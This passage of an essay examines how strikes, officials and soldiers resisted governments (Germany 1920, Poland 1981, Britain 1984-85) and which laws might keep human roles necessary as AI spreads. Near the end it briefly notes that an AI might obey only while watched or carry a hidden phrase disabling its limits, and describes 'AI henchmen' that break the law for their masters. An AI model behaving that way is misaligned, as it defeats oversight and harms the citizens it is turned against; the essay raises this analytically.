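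Kapp offered the union leader Carl Legien a share in his government. When Legien refused, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution, and in several towns soldiers fired on strikers. The strike continued, and on 17 March Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up. As the brigade marched out of Berlin the next day, its men fired machine guns into a jeering crowd and killed 12 people.

Schneider thinks so many joined because they still hoped for what the revolution had promised, such as public ownership of key industries, and because the split between Social Democrats and Communists could still be repaired. According to Brecht, officials had a clear reason to refuse because the coup was directed against the constitutional president, so those who wanted to obey the law knew whom to obey. In January 1933 the president himself appointed Hitler, so officials no longer had that reason. The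 unions didn't call a general strike in 1933. By then they were weak and divided, and with about six million Germans out of work, employers could easily have replaced strikers.

The strikers may not have defeated Kapp alone. Brecht gives equal weight to the workers, the loyalty of senior officials and the shallowness of the plot. *Hetzpolitik — Aufbaupolitik*, a German magazine article, mocks the plotters for leaving the Reichsbank, the post, the telegraph office and the railway ministry unoccupied. Better planning might have helped Kapp hold on longer, but soldiers who seized a telegraph office would still have needed people to run it.

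The army was also divided. Commanders and many officials in the eastern provinces accepted Kapp, the Stuttgart garrison stayed loyal to Ebert, and most other commanders waited to see who would win. The strike therefore defeated one part of the army while much of the rest stood aside.

A few weeks later the army did act together. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, about 50,000 armed workers had kept fighting for their revolutionary demands after the unions called off the general strike. Troops who would not fire on the Freikorps now joined Freikorps units in attacking these workers. They killed more than 1,000 people and crushed the uprising by early April. The workers had probably lost sympathy by taking up arms, but they had also lost the support of the officials, the government and most other strikers.

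The unions had returned to work in exchange for promises, and the government broke most of them. It had agreed to take account of their demands on choosing ministers, punishing the plotters and taking over key industries. Only one plotter went to prison, and much of the Ehrhardt Brigade joined the regular army. Prussia, the largest German state, did more, dismissing 88 heads of rural districts who had been willing to follow Kapp. The unions had the weakness that Acemoglu and Robinson describe in theory. They could force the government to make promises during the strike, but they had little power over it a month later.

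### Poland, December 1981

In August 1980, Poland's communist government considered martial law in response to a wave of strikes but dropped the idea as impossible to carry out, according to the state's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN, 2006). Instead it allowed Solidarity, the first independent trade union in the Soviet bloc. Within two months officials were drafting lists of people to intern.

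Solidarity was at its strongest in the spring of 1981. On 27 March, after police beat several of its activists, at least 12 million people in Poland stopped work for four hours. About as many had struck against the Kapp putsch in Germany, but Poland had little more than half the population. The Polish government continued to prepare for martial law but held off because it feared how people would react.

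Over the following months the government tried to wear the union down. IPN describes an interior ministry plan to keep tension high, so that further strikes could serve as a pretext for martial law. Support for Solidarity fell from 74 per cent in September to 58 per cent in late November, while confidence in the government rose from 30 to 51 per cent. Polls in a communist state may overstate support for the government, but its leaders believed them, and IPN thinks they strongly influenced the decision to impose martial law. In October the government also made conscripts who were due to go home serve two more months. This delayed the arrival of new recruits, many of whom had spent the past year around Solidarity.

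On the night of 12 December the authorities cut every telephone line in the country, including those of the ambulance and fire services. They detained more than 3,000 people before morning, including nearly all of Solidarity's national leaders. According to the exhibition text *Martial Law 1981-1983* by Chwastek, Duber and Miwa-Młot, 70,000 soldiers and 30,000 police were on the streets within hours. The government put the most important workplaces under military control, so employees who refused to work could face a military court.

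Workers occupied just over 200 workplaces, and the authorities cleared 40 of them by force. At the Wujek coal mine in Katowice, tanks broke through the wall and a special police platoon shot nine miners dead. About 1,000 men at the Piast mine held out underground until 28 December.

The government divided the work between its forces, which reduced the risk that soldiers, police or officials would refuse orders or change sides. Conscripts mostly patrolled, guarded roads and drove tanks, while the riot police did most of the beating and shooting. As a result, few conscripts had to decide whether to fire on people like their own families.

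According to IPN, some judges refused to pass sentence in political cases, a few dozen prosecutors refused to take part in the fast-track trials, and some police officers fled to the West. But the refusals were scattered, and the government could work around them. It dismissed 25 judges for union activity and sent many cases to military courts.

The people who had stopped the country in March did not do so in December, although they probably disliked the government just as much. The telephones were dead and their leaders were in custody, so workers in each factory had to decide whether to strike without knowing whether anyone else had. That made it hard to win over people who would join only if enough others did. Many were also tired after a year of shortages. Even if Polish soldiers had changed sides, Soviet ones might have replaced them.

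Martial law lasted 586 days. The government interned about 10,000 people, and a call for nationwide strikes in November 1982 failed. Soldiers could make miners go to work, but the economy did not recover. In 1982 output fell by 5.5 per cent and prices roughly doubled, even though there were few strikes. Solidarity survived underground, and after new strikes in 1988 the government opened talks with it. By then Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union and was unlikely to send troops. In June 1989 Solidarity won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest.

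### Britain, 1984 to 1985

Before they lost, the British miners had defeated one government and made another back down. Their strikes in 1972 and 1974 caused power cuts and a three-day working week, and the second helped to bring down Edward Heath's Conservative government. In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government announced the closure of 23 pits. The country had only about six weeks' supply of coal, so the government withdrew the plan when the miners threatened to strike.

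By 1984 the British government had enough coal at the power stations for at least six months. It had also arranged for police from across the country to move quickly to wherever pickets gathered, and the electricity industry was ready to burn much more oil. A Conservative report had recommended similar preparations in 1978.

The strike began in Yorkshire on 6 March 1984 over pit closures, and about 142,000 miners took part. The National Union of Mineworkers never held a national ballot, having lost three in 1982 and 1983. More than a fifth of miners worked from the beginning. In Nottinghamshire, where the pits were productive and miners felt fairly safe from closure, only about 2,000 of 32,000 stayed out for the whole strike. The Nottinghamshire miners who worked resemble the groups in Park and Tegmark's model that see no reason to help because they expect to be harmed later or not at all.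 The government closed their pits too, most of them within about ten years.

Other workers had various reasons not to join the strike. Many railway workers and seamen refused to move coal, but lorry drivers carried it instead. Steelworkers kept their furnaces supplied because they feared that if their works shut during the strike, it might never reopen. Power station workers kept burning the coal they had. Dockworkers walked out twice that summer, mainly to protect their own jobs, and soon went back. The lack of a ballot gave reluctant union leaders an excuse not to join, and laws passed in 1980 and 1982 let employers sue a union that struck in sympathy.

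British civil servants had fought the same government separately. They held a 21-week pay strike in 1981 and won little. In January 1984 Thatcher banned unions at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Civil servants staged a one-day protest on 28 February, a week before the miners walked out, but the two disputes never merged.

The government came closest to losing in the autumn. By law, nobody could mine coal without safety supervisors present, and these belonged to a separate union with about 17,000 members. They voted by 82 per cent to strike, which would have shut the Nottinghamshire pits as well. In October they called the strike off after the state-owned Coal Board promised to change the way it reviewed pit closures. The supervisors were a small group, but they were in a stronger position than the miners and could probably have changed the result had they not settled for much less.

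There were no power cuts that winter, and on 3 March 1985 the miners voted to return to work without an agreement. Police had arrested more than 11,000 people. The strike cost the government about 2.75 billion pounds in extra borrowing, which it was willing to pay. Britain had about 175 working pits in 1983, and the last deep mine closed in December 2015.

### What the statistics add

Three cases chosen because they differ cannot show how often resistance works. The best-known attempt to measure that is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53 per cent of the time and violent ones about 26 per cent.

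Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to the number and variety of people who take part. The average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000 active participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because old people, parents and cautious people can join a boycott more easily than a guerrilla army. A broad movement is also more likely to include the relatives and neighbours of soldiers and officials. They estimate that the largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 per cent chance of causing defections in the security forces, and that campaigns with defections were much more likely to win.

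Who takes part also seems to matter. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig found that movements dominated by industrial workers were especially likely to lead to democracy. They suggest that such workers are able to disrupt an economy and organised enough to do it.

Chenoweth claimed that no movement had failed once 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, but later identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. The rule also depends on when a campaign is judged to have ended. In Poland, about a third of the population joined a warning strike, nearly ten times the threshold, yet the government crushed the Solidarity union nine months later. Chenoweth and Stephan count Solidarity as a success because they treat the whole period up to 1989 as one campaign.

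Resistance campaigns now succeed less often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns for revolutionary change succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell even further, to about 8 per cent. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. She also thinks that movements now rely too much on street demonstrations, which are quick to organise online, and too little on strikes. The German case fits this, since Kapp could have ignored a march through Berlin for much longer than he could do without the telephone exchange. Governments have also learned to respond to movements more effectively, and surveillance may be part of how they do it.

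The data have serious limits. The list includes only campaigns that attracted at least 1,000 people, so it leaves out many that the police broke up at the start. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge this problem, which probably makes resistance look more successful than it is, especially nonviolent resistance, because nonviolent movements are easier to miss when they fail early. Alexei Anisin argues that the list omits many campaigns and that sorting them into violent and nonviolent hides those in which unarmed crowds fought the police. Charles Butcher and Isak Svensson found that large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin in countries with a lot of manufacturing. If people mostly start campaigns where they already have leverage, success rates are weak evidence of what would happen to people without it.

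Cause and effect also run in both directions. Soldiers are more likely to change sides when they expect the government to fall, and people are more likely to join a movement that seems to be winning. The next table shows how misleading this can be, using an invented example of 100 campaigns, half against weak governments and half against strong ones, in which defection has no effect.

| Invented example | Campaigns with defections | Campaigns without |
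|---|---|---|
| Against weak governments | 32 of 40 succeed | 8 of 10 succeed |
| Against strong governments | 2 of 10 succeed | 8 of 40 succeed |
| All campaigns | 34 of 50 succeed (68%) | 16 of 50 succeed (32%) |

Defection surely helps, since a government that can't find anybody to clear a square has lost control of it. But the size of its effect in the real data is uncertain, because soldiers also abandon governments that are already weak. That alone could make campaigns with defections succeed more than twice as often, even if defection had no effect.

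A single refusal may achieve little. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army units, refused to lead it into Beijing against student protesters. The government replaced him, and the unit took part in the attack of 3 and 4 June. Soldiers killed at least several hundred people in the attack. A court martial sent Xu to prison.

### How many groups did it take?

The table includes the Polish strikes of 1980 and the Ruhr rising because in each case the same workers got a very different result a little earlier or later.

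| Conflict | Workers | Officials | Armed forces and police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch, March 1920 | General strike | Most in Berlin refused to cooperate | Divided | Coup failed in five days |
| Ruhr rising, spring 1920 | Armed rising in one region | Served the government | Obeyed | Crushed |
| Poland, August 1980 | Mass strikes | Mostly obeyed | Government did not risk using them | Union became legal |
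| Poland, December 1981 | Scattered strikes | A few refused | Obeyed | Union banned until 1989 |
| British miners, 1984–85 | One divided industry | Obeyed | Police obeyed | Strike failed |

In these conflicts, workers alone never beat a government that was willing to use force and had forces willing to obey. Polish workers won in 1980 without help from soldiers or officials, but only while the government doubted that it could use force. Workers and officials defeated Kapp without soldiers joining the strike. It was enough that much of the army did nothing. This suggests that soldiers can protect other groups by hesitating, which requires much less of them than mutiny. Soldiers neither hesitated nor mutinied in 1830, when labourers broke threshing machines.

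But counting the groups that resisted leaves out other important differences between these cases. Kapp was an outsider who had to persuade officials to obey him, whereas Jaruzelski, the Polish leader, already commanded the ministries, the police and the army. AI is more likely to strengthen governments already in office, so Poland is probably the better guide. Resisters also had different aims. The British miners wanted to keep pits open, not overthrow anybody, so police officers and civil servants had little reason to think the constitution was at stake.

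All of these governments still needed people afterwards, which limits what the cases can show about AI. Ebert's government needed the railway workers back at work. The Polish government could occupy a mine but needed willing workers to repair the economy, and that need helped persuade it to negotiate in 1989. If it could have run the mines and shipyards with machines, it might have felt no pressure to talk to Solidarity.

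The miners' strike comes closest to what AI might do, because the government had a substitute ready and could wait. But the government still depended on lorry drivers, power station workers and safety supervisors, and any of these groups could have stopped the power supply by refusing to work. It won because they did not refuse. If AI could have done their jobs, refusing would not have stopped the supply.

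A modern Kapp with capable enough AI could pay his soldiers, run the telephones and issue valid orders without Brecht's stamps. A strike by 12 million people would still hurt the country, but it might not stop him from governing. He would need control of the AI systems, though, and perhaps a few dozen people could lock him out of them.

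## Can law or policy keep some human roles indispensable for longer?

A legislature cannot stop AI from becoming able to do a clerk's work, but it can forbid a ministry to use it, tax firms that use it, or require the army to keep human soldiers. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) describes companies' rush to adopt AI as a series of deliberate economic decisions, which suggests that people could also choose which roles are lost first and how far apart the losses come. But a firm that keeps its staff while its rivals replace theirs may be at a serious disadvantage.

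### Why firms find it hard to hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector of identical competing firms whose workers are also customers, so replacing workers reduces sales. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the sector.

This example puts one of their illustrations into dollars. A worker costs 100 dollars a day and AI can do her job for 30, so replacing her saves 70. She recovers 30 dollars through new work or benefits, which leaves her 70 dollars short. She would have spent half of that in the sector, so the sector loses 35 dollars of sales. Seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that replaced her loses only 5 dollars. Fitting AI into a job costs a firm one dollar for each per cent of its jobs already automated. Each firm therefore keeps automating until that cost reaches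 70 − 5 = 65 dollars, at 65 per cent of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35 dollars and stop at 35 per cent.

In general, firms acting separately automate a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of jobs, while firms acting together automate (s − ℓ)/k. Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the lost sales, N is the number of firms and k is how fast the fitting cost rises. The gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms and is zero under a monopoly.

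Workers and firms both lose from the extra automation. In the example, it lowers average income per original worker from 75.50 to 54.50 dollars a day, and it lowers the profit each firm gains from automation from 6.10 to 1.60 dollars per worker. Firms that foresee these losses still automate this much, because each firm's most profitable choice is the same whatever the others do. The table applies the paper's formulas to possible remedies.

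| Seven firms in the example | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 65% |
| Five firms keep a pact | 45% in those five, 65% in the others |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 65% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61% |
| Tax of 30 dollars a day per automated job | 35% |

A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates, and a profit tax takes the same percentage of its profit, so neither changes how much automation is best for the firm. A pact could work only if all seven firms kept it, and each would gain by breaking it.

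The weakest assumption is that owners spend none of their gains in the sector. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a reply to an essay predicting an AI-driven collapse, argues that the new output has to go somewhere and won't all end up in currency hoards. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow for some spending by owners, but if owners spent half their profits in the sector, firms in the example would still automate 61 per cent of jobs. They also think the problem would be larger in a model with many sectors, because layoffs in one sector would reduce sales in all. That holds only if total spending falls, and their model has no central bank, which might prevent the fall.

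Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find the same basic problem, but in their analysis a central bank turns the slump into a boom if it keeps everyone employed. The bank might not always manage this. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers seldom cut pay in cash terms, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers could require interest rates below zero.

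Automation could also slow without any law or policy. Fortune (2026) reports that the financial firm Citadel argues rapid automation would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. If AI's cost in the example rose from 30 to 50 dollars, the seven firms would automate 45 per cent of jobs if they decided separately and 15 per cent if they decided together, the same 30-point gap as before.

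The model's claim that profits will fall is therefore doubtful. Its explanation of why voluntary restraint fails is more convincing, since a firm that holds back gives up a saving its rivals keep. The authors' proposed tax would slow automation but would not preserve workers' leverage. If AI became free, the taxed firms would still automate 65 per cent of jobs. If only one country taxed automation, firms might also move it abroad, as the authors acknowledge.

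### Requiring a person to decide

Governments do not lose customers to rivals, so a legislature can protect officials more easily than factory workers. A New York law signed in December 2024 comes close to protecting officials' leverage directly. As signed, it barred state agencies from letting software decide matters such as unemployment benefits without continuing human monitoring, and it protected state employees from losing hours or duties to AI.

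Rules for the police tend to have more exceptions. Under the European Union's AI Act, two competent people must separately confirm a match from systems such as live facial recognition before anyone acts on it. The duty has not yet taken effect, and governments may waive it for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

The main objection to requiring a person is that they end up approving the AI's work without checking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which found that as AI grows more reliable, it becomes too expensive to give people a reason to check it carefully. If software makes a mistake in one file in 1,000, an official who reviews 50 files a day would see a mistake about once a month, and her manager could hardly tell whether she had read the other files. An office may also have too few people to check anything,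 as the security lead at the Department of Agriculture complained.

Better rules could prevent some of this. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and a benefits office could do the same with faulty files. A law could also limit how many refusals one official may sign in a day, so that a government couldn't give all the signing to its few most obedient staff. Even a formality can give officials some leverage if decisions are invalid without it, which is why Arnold Brecht took the Chancellery's stamps in 1920. But there need to be many signers, and they need to be hard to dismiss, or the government will appoint others.

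Another objection is that requiring human staff would make public services worse. If the law had required people to answer every simple call to Social Security, callers would probably have waited longer. Legislators could address this by requiring a human decision only when the state wants to refuse something or take it away. California has a similar rule for private health insurers. Since 2025, only a doctor or other qualified professional, not software, may refuse care there as medically unnecessary. A benefits agency could likewise let software approve claims in seconds and leave every refusal to an official.

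Such a rule might not cost much. Keeping 50,000 caseworkers at 120,000 dollars each would cost 6 billion dollars a year, less than a thousandth of US federal spending. It is less clear whether voters would pay for staff who might obstruct the government those voters had elected.

### Soldiers, and machines that refuse

The Pentagon's current rules on autonomous weapons don't reserve any task for human soldiers. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a stricter rule barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. The government could use them abroad, or at home against invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could put down a human uprising. Of all their proposals, this one would most clearly preserve soldiers' leverage, because a ruler would still have to persuade people to shoot.

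The rule has gaps. A government could call protesters foreign agents. It could also turn general-purpose robots into weapons, so Davidson and colleagues want the rules to cover what a machine could do as well as its stated purpose. An army that had automated its foreign wars might have very few human soldiers left, and a leader could choose those few for loyalty, so the rule would need to be paired with a minimum number of human soldiers.

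Their other proposals would spread control of the machines among more people. Junior officers might each command a small group of weapons, or large groups of weapons might need approval from several senior people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Several companies would supply the systems, and people could shut the weapons down with a switch that did not depend on the AI's judgement. These measures would protect the leverage of a few officers, judges and engineers but do little for an ordinary infantryman.

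Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this argument for the government's most coercive domestic work, such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons. It contrasts law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their masters and have no fear of prison. A tax agency's henchmen could choose the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of the decision. Fines and lawsuits are a weak remedy, because legal immunities protect governments even when they break the law. Congress could instead fund AI for this work only if agencies first proved, by a statutory test, that it obeyed a core set of laws.

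An AI that refused illegal orders would do part of what a conscientious official does. One reason to choose law over ethics as the standard, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, is that courts can settle disputes about what the law means. But law-following AI would carry out cruel orders that were legal, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could make more of them legal. It also would not strike for better pay. It would therefore take over the refusal of illegal orders from officials and soldiers while making those people easier to replace.

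O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave several questions open, such as which laws to include and whether Congress would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. Also, no one yet knows how to train AI to obey reliably. A system might behave well only when someone is watching, or a hidden phrase might switch off its limits.

Contracts could impose some of the same limits sooner, but a government might avoid them by switching suppliers. In the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, another supplier signed within hours. This suggests Davidson and colleagues were too optimistic in thinking such limits would be hard to remove because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms alone. A condition Congress attached to funding would be harder to avoid because it would apply to every supplier.

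### A right to bargain over machines

Bargaining rights let workers use the leverage they have now to win lasting protection, as the East Coast dockworkers did with limits on automation. American federal employees have a much weaker right, because the law lets an agency bargain over the "technology, methods, and means of performing work" but does not require it to. President Biden ordered agencies to bargain over these subjects in 2021, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If Congress made such bargaining compulsory, officials could delay new software or demand staffing levels in return for accepting it.

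The model of competing firms shows why such deals may fail in private industry. A union that won high severance pay would make automation more expensive for its employer, but it could not bargain with rivals that automated anyway. Agreements covering a whole sector would reduce this problem, although foreign firms could remain outside them. Such deals may also be inefficient, because a union may protect its current members at the expense of customers and people who never get hired.

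Some workers could bargain with AI companies rather than with their employers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate together over the use of their work in AI systems. Competition authorities would have to promise not to treat these groups as illegal cartels. Since information is nearly free to copy, its price tends towards zero when each producer sells alone. A group that withheld new work could ask for money and for limits on how companies used the work. Its leverage would last only as long as developers needed new human work, and it could not withdraw what their models had already learned.

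### Paying people who are no longer needed

Taxes and public ownership can replace income after workers lose their leverage, but they don't make anyone harder to replace. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on the tokens that AI systems process, which computing providers would check and report to the government. At a rate of 10 per cent, 1 dollar of AI use would raise 10 cents. Countries would collect the tax where people used the AI, so those without data centres would also benefit.

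The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would presumably pay nothing, so the tax would give it no reason to keep them. The tax might also raise little revenue. If AI did a clerk's work for 5,000 dollars a year, even a tax that covered business use would raise 500 dollars, while a clerk earning 50,000 might have brought in 10,000 in income and payroll taxes.

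Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the token tax while they still depend on their citizens. But a government funded by token taxes would not depend on its citizens for revenue, which is the situation Irwin and colleagues fear. Paying the proceeds directly to citizens would help only if the government could not stop the payments.

Public ownership raises the same problem. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year to a fund that would pay every adult. Alaska has run a smaller fund of this kind on oil money since 1976. Its constitution protects the savings, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments to residents, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Citizens who held voting shares themselves would have some say over AI companies, but they would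 still need a court that could make the companies obey.

### Whom to protect longest

The best group to protect depends on how many groups it takes to stop an abuse. In the earlier invented example, officials lost their leverage in 2032, workers in 2036 and soldiers in 2042. If soldiers alone could stop a ruler, a law that kept them necessary until 2052 would add ten years of protection. If it took two groups, that law would add no protection, but keeping workers necessary until 2042 would add six years. If it took all three, only keeping officials necessary for longer would help at first.

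Davidson and colleagues consider replacing soldiers the most dangerous step, because a leader with an obedient robot army could ignore every other law. That is a good reason to keep human soldiers longest, provided that enough of them would refuse to attack civilians and that a small loyal unit could not do it instead. The Polish and British cases make it doubtful that enough would refuse. In Germany in 1920, however, much of the army helped the strikers just by standing aside.

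The law would need to protect at least one other human role besides soldiers, and judges, prosecutors and police officers are probably the easiest to keep. The state employs them, and there are few enough of them that requiring humans to decide on arrests, charges and sentences would cost little compared with protecting every office worker. If police arrested a protest's organisers before it began, soldiers might never receive an order they could refuse, and a judge who could release the organisers would matter more than the soldiers.

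Protecting workers for as long as soldiers and officials would help more families, but competition between firms and countries makes it the most expensive choice. Governments would give up almost nothing by banning the use of autonomous weapons against citizens today, because none yet has robots that could put down an uprising. The ban would be harder to pass once a government had them.
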